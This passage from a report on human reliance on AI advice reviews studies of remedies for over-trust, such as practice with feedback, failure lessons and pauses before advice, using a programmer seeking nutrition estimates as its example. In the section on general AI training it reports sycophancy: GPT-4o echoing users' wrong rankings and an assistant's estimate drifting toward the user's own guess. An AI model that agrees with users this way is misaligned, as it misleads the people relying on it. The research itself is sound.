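Like the gauge experiments, these tested only the effects of a failure, so separate assistants might not prevent success with code from raising trust in nutrition advice. Suppose a developer moved the programmer's nutrition questions to an assistant with its own name and voice. If she had trusted the old assistant's carbohydrate figures because it wrote good code, she should trust the new one's less. But she may know that both assistants run on the same model, and then her experience with code is as relevant as before. She may also take an assistant that answers only nutrition questions for a specialist and trust it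 more. Even if she doesn't, she might readily follow its advice, as most people in the chat experiments by Jones and colleagues did with an AI they had just encountered.

The students also heard about every failure at once, which made it easy to judge each room on its record. The programmer's new assistant would have a separate record that she couldn't see. To test whether using separate assistants reduces carryover, researchers would have to vary how well an AI did at one task, then have either the same assistant or a new one give the same advice on another task. If separation works, the earlier record should influence people less when the assistant is new.

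### Practice with the answers in view

Feedback in the new field gives people a reason to change their minds about an adviser. In the chat experiments, an adviser's record affected how often people followed its advice only when they saw the correct answers. Even with feedback, people can learn slowly. In the three-task delegation experiment, they changed their beliefs after each answer by about half as much as Bayes' rule implied.

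Halving each step far more than doubles the number of answers a person needs to see before she stops deferring to the assistant. Suppose the programmer expects her assistant to be right on 90% of yes-or-no nutrition questions, but it is right on only 60%. She is right 70% of the time without it, so she should stop deferring to it once her estimate falls below 70%. The number of answers this takes depends on how firmly she holds her first estimate. The table shows this firmness as the number of earlier answers to which she gives the same weight.

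| Her starting belief is worth | Answers needed at the full Bayesian rate | Answers needed at half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 earlier answers | 10 | 42 |
| 10 earlier answers | 20 | 82 |
| 50 earlier answers | 100 | 402 |

These are averages, and the actual number would vary by chance. The half-rate figures are about four times as large because Bayes' rule gives each new answer less influence as the evidence builds up, so someone who updates too little after the early answers has to catch up through ever smaller adjustments. At two questions a day, 82 answers would take the programmer six weeks, and she would have to weigh her food each time to check the assistant's answer.

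The diagram experiment by Anthis and colleagues is consistent with this rate, though perhaps by coincidence. People's bids implied that their estimates differed by 12 points between the tool's best and worst records. If their starting belief carried as much weight as ten answers, the difference should have been 20 points at the Bayesian rate and about 12 at half that rate.

A developer could speed up this learning with a practice session on photos of meals whose carbohydrate content is known. If the programmer updated at half the Bayesian rate, after 20 questions she would still expect the assistant to be right about 77% of the time, so she would defer to it. Telling her at the end that it got 12 of the 20 right might help more than showing her the individual results, because she wouldn't have to keep count.

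Without feedback, people judge an adviser by how much it agrees with them, as they did with the virtual advisers in the dot experiments. Lu and Yin found in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* that people's reliance on a model depended on how much it agreed with them on questions they felt confident about.

### Teaching people where an AI fails

Users who learn through practice must also work out for themselves what the AI's mistakes have in common, and many can't. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) recall an earlier experiment of theirs in which people studied a simulated AI's strengths and weaknesses and described the patterns in their own words. Only half of the descriptions were accurate, and the people who wrote accurate ones did significantly better at the task.

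The new study automated this step. An algorithm searched for groups of similar cases in which people tended to wrongly rely on the AI or wrongly ignore it. A language model then described each group in a sentence. In each lesson, a person tried one case from a group and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read the group's description, how accurate people and the AI were on such cases, and advice to use or ignore the AI. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

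The researchers tested the lessons on two tasks. In the first, about 50 people in each group looked for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads. The second used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
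| People with the AI, after the lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Advice to use or ignore the AI on each question, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic lights, the lessons raised accuracy by about 5 points (p = 0.042) without making people more suspicious of the AI in general. People who had taken the lessons chose to use the AI's answer on 26% of the photos, compared with 17% for those who had not, and they decided faster. Everyone had already seen a card showing the AI's accuracy on several kinds of photo, so the lessons helped beyond what the card did.

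The experiment with exam questions is closer to the problem of carryover. The researchers chose five subjects in which GPT-3.5 was much better than its average, five in which it was much worse and four in between. The lessons made no detectable difference, though a gain of up to 4 points remains possible. One reason may be that people knew too little to benefit. If GPT-3.5 still beat them in most of its weak subjects, learning which subjects were weak would give them little reason to overrule it. The researchers add that its explanations often included expressions of uncertainty, so people may already have known to be cautious. People seemed to do worse when they got advice on each question without lessons, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

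An even shorter lesson may help when the contrast between strong and weak cases is sharper. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) cites an experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a brief session explained that a model can perform differently on different data. The session reduced people's over-reliance on the model when the data was unlike its training data. The programmer needs to learn something similar about code and nutrition.

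Developers can only teach users about failures they have already found. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes having users debug an AI themselves, and points out that people often need advice on kinds of data the AI hasn't been tested on. Unlike a lesson about carbohydrates in mixed dishes, a habit of looking for weaknesses might help the programmer with her next unfamiliar topic.

### Correcting people's view of their own skill

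Whether people should follow an AI also depends on their own accuracy, which they often misjudge. In a study by He and colleagues, 249 people took two sets of six hard logic questions. They answered each question, saw advice from an AI that was right on four of the six, and could then change their answer. People who had overestimated their score on the first set agreed with the AI 59% of the time, compared with about 70% for everyone else. Overconfidence therefore mainly made people rely too little on the AI.

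Between the two sets, half the participants took a tutorial with four more questions, which gave the correct answers and explained why any wrong choice was wrong. Among those who had misjudged their score on the first set, the average error in their estimates then fell from 1.7 questions to 1.1. Accuracy fell from 73% to 55% among those who had underestimated themselves and rose from 46% to 51% among those who had overestimated themselves, though the rise was not statistically significant.

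He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial helped overconfident people and made underconfident ones feel superior to the AI. But much of this pattern could have arisen without a tutorial. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and those who score lower have often been unlucky. That luck is unlikely to last into the next six questions, so both groups' scores should move towards the average, and their estimates of their own scores should become more accurate. A fairer test compares everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who didn't, and these two groups showed no significant difference in accuracy or reliance on the second set of questions.

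### General training in AI

Broader training has had mixed results. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (May 2026), Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene had 60 people with little experience of chatbots rank items by usefulness for surviving various emergencies. Twice before training and twice after, participants made a ranking, discussed it with GPT-4o and then gave a final ranking. Everyone watched a video about AI's limitations, including its tendency to agree with users. One group then learned general tips for writing prompts. The other learned how to counter AI's tendency to agree, for example by leaving their own assumptions out of the prompt and asking for criticism and evidence.

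The specialised training did not significantly improve final accuracy, and accuracy did not rise significantly from before the training to after it. A study this small could have missed a modest benefit, and it had no untrained group for comparison because both groups saw the first video. The training did change GPT-4o's replies, which became less likely to repeat a user's wrong item at the same place in the ranking but still included about as many of users' wrong items overall.

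People who began with worse rankings also got worse advice. An AI that builds on what its user says may therefore be least helpful in the fields the user knows least about. If the programmer tells her assistant that the plate looks like 60 g of carbohydrate, the assistant's estimate may move towards 60 g and seem to confirm hers.

A school workshop did somewhat better. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, a 2026 classroom study, compared pupils who took a short AI-literacy workshop with pupils who didn't. Those who took it were less willing to accept vague prompts and asked more follow-up questions when working on science problems with a language model. They also did modestly better on the final task, but scores were low in both groups.

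Professional training doesn't fully protect people from bad advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which doctors saw either correct or partly wrong recommendations from a language model. According to the newsletter AI-Rx, they scored about 85% with the correct recommendations and 73% with the partly wrong ones. All the doctors had been trained to use AI, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without that training. Part of the gap must also come from correct advice raising scores rather than wrong advice lowering them.

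### Thinking before seeing the advice

Designers can build a pause into software rather than rely on people to stop and think on their own. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces such "cognitive forcing functions" to medicine and aviation, where checklists and time-outs interrupt quick judgments.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them on a task much like the programmer's. 199 people looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. Results for the three kinds of pause did not differ significantly,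 so the table combines them.

| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice after a pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The pauses cut over-reliance by a quarter, but people still did much worse on the questions the AI got wrong than they would have done without it. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the pauses must also have led people to answer some other questions wrongly. The averages imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67% on the three-quarters of questions the AI got right.

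People found the software with pauses more complex. Across all the designs, those who trusted the AI more, or liked the software more, tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. The benefit of the pauses depended somewhat on personality. Only people who enjoy mental effort improved significantly on the complete task, including the replacement, when the AI was wrong, though they and other people improved by similar amounts at choosing the ingredient to replace.

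Later results have been less consistent. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three such interventions failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work suggesting that such interventions can make over-reliance worse, and mentions the "alert fatigue" of doctors who see too many warnings. Participants in the chat experiments answered every question before talking to the AI, and many still switched from right answers to wrong ones. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the AI's, but it doesn't help them judge which is better.

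### Which remedies are worth the effort?

The remedies differ in what they ask of users and in how much good advice they lead people to reject.

| Remedy | Effect on decisions | Effort for the user | Effect on use of good advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate assistants (Lopez and colleagues) | No reliable effect on use | Almost none | May have held it back |
| Practice with feedback | Large in the chat experiments | Possibly dozens of checked answers | No sign of harm |
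| Lessons on where the AI fails (Mozannar and colleagues) | About 5 points on one task, none detected on another | A few lessons for each field | Overall use rose on the task where accuracy improved |
| Tutorial on one's own skill (He and colleagues) | None detected overall | Four worked questions | Unclear |
| General AI training (Koyuturk and colleagues) | None detected on accuracy | Two videos | Not measured |
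| A pause before the advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 19 points when the AI was wrong, almost none overall | An extra step on every question | About 5 points lower accuracy when the AI was right |

Many studies would miss the harm in the last column. Raees and Papangelis find that researchers have focused on over-reliance and paid less attention to people ignoring good advice. Researchers have also mostly measured single encounters, so little is known about whether a lesson lasts or whether people start clicking through a pause without thinking.

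No study in the table showed people an AI with a strong record in one field and then tested whether a remedy stopped them from relying on it too much in another. Lessons on the AI's specific failures look the most promising, because they can lower trust in the weak field without lowering it in the strong one. Practice can do the same if the correct answers are easy to get. General training is easier to provide, but it doesn't teach the programmer that carbohydrates are a weak point for the AI.

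A pause could also be useful if it appeared only in fields where the assistant is weak. If it had the same effects as in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, it would improve accuracy only where the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. Suppose an assistant is right about code 95% of the time and about nutrition 60% of the time. With a pause on every question, the programmer would get about 4 fewer right answers per 100 questions on code and about 5 more on nutrition. She would do better to pause only on nutrition questions, and to make her own estimate of the carbohydrates without telling it to the assistant.
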